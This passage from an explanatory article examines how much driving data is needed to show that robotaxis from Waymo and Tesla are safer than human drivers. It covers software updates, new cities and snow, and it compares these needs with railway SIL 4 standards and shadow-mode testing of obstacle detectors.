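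The national average is also only a rough benchmark for a city taxi, because it includes freeways and country roads. A fair comparison would use the death rate for human driving on the same kinds of street. The calculation counts every death in a crash involving the system, including those another driver caused, so it measures the safety of the whole vehicle in traffic, not its perception alone.

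### A good record without a prior proof

A company can build up a good record without first proving that its system is safe. After its first million driverless miles, even a record with no deaths could have supported only the claim that the death rate was at most 3 per million miles, 250 times the human average, so the company had to base its decision to continue on other evidence. The short distance limited the possible harm. Cars ten times as deadly as human drivers would have caused 0.12 deaths on average over a million miles.

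Gradual expansion keeps the early risk small while the company gathers evidence. It still exposes the public to a risk that nobody has measured, and it works only if the company notices failures and restricts the cars quickly. Waymo owns its fleet, so it could change where its cars drove on the day of the San Antonio flood. Tesla can update its software remotely, but its customers choose when and where to drive.

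Matching human drivers is a much less demanding safety target for a robotaxi than meeting the strictest railway standards. At an assumed average speed of 20 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles take about 13.6 million hours. Even if no dangerous failure occurred in that time, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about 22 times the most lenient SIL 4 rate of 10⁻⁸. Waymo's system could therefore be much safer than human drivers and still have far too little evidence for SIL 4.

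### New software, new cities and rare weather

The 271.3 million miles were driven by many software versions. If a company released a major update every quarter and each version drove 50 million miles without a death, the upper limit on each version's death rate would be 6 per 100 million miles, five times the human average. Treating every version as new would be too strict, since most of the software may stay the same. But anyone who adds the miles together assumes that no update has made the cars more dangerous.

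For injuries, a company can check this assumption fairly quickly. Over 50 million miles, Waymo's past rate would produce about 34 injury crashes and the human rate about 189. An update that made the cars as dangerous as human drivers would therefore show up clearly within three months, but one that caused one extra death per 100 million miles could go unnoticed for years.

Streets, weather and driving habits differ between cities, so a low average crash rate does not show that the cars are equally safe everywhere. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was much lower than that of human drivers overall, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin result may be chance, because the overall rate implies only about 64 crashes in all the cities together. El Español reports that Waymo plans to reach Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028.

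Toronto has snowy winters, but the cars' record so far includes hardly any driving in snow. If snow made the cars ten times as likely to crash, and 0.1% of their past miles were in snow, it would have raised the overall crash rate by only 0.9%. In a city where 10% of the miles were in snow, it would raise the rate by 90%. A company can avoid this increase by not operating in snow, provided that it recognises unsuitable weather in time.

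More miles also do not guarantee that a system can handle rare scenes. NHTSA's letter quotes a post in which Tesla says its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes and concludes that FSD can react safely to any strange scene, "no matter how rare". A large fleet records more rare scenes, but developers still have to find them, label them correctly and test the software on them. The crashes under investigation involved glare and other conditions that NHTSA considers relatively common.

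### What railways could collect

Main-line railways would build up operating hours much more slowly than robotaxi companies. A fleet of 100 driverless trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would take six years to reach the 3 million hours in the earlier example of a detector that may miss 1% of obstacles.

Railways also have less scope to learn from minor accidents, because a train at 100 kilometres per hour needs about 600 metres to stop, while a robotaxi in a city can often stop within a few tens of metres. Railways could instead run the detector in shadow mode on trains that still have drivers. With 1,000 such trains, they would collect 3 million hours in about seven months. They would need a separate record of the obstacles, since the driver and the camera can both miss the same person, and a new record whenever an update changed how the detector worked.
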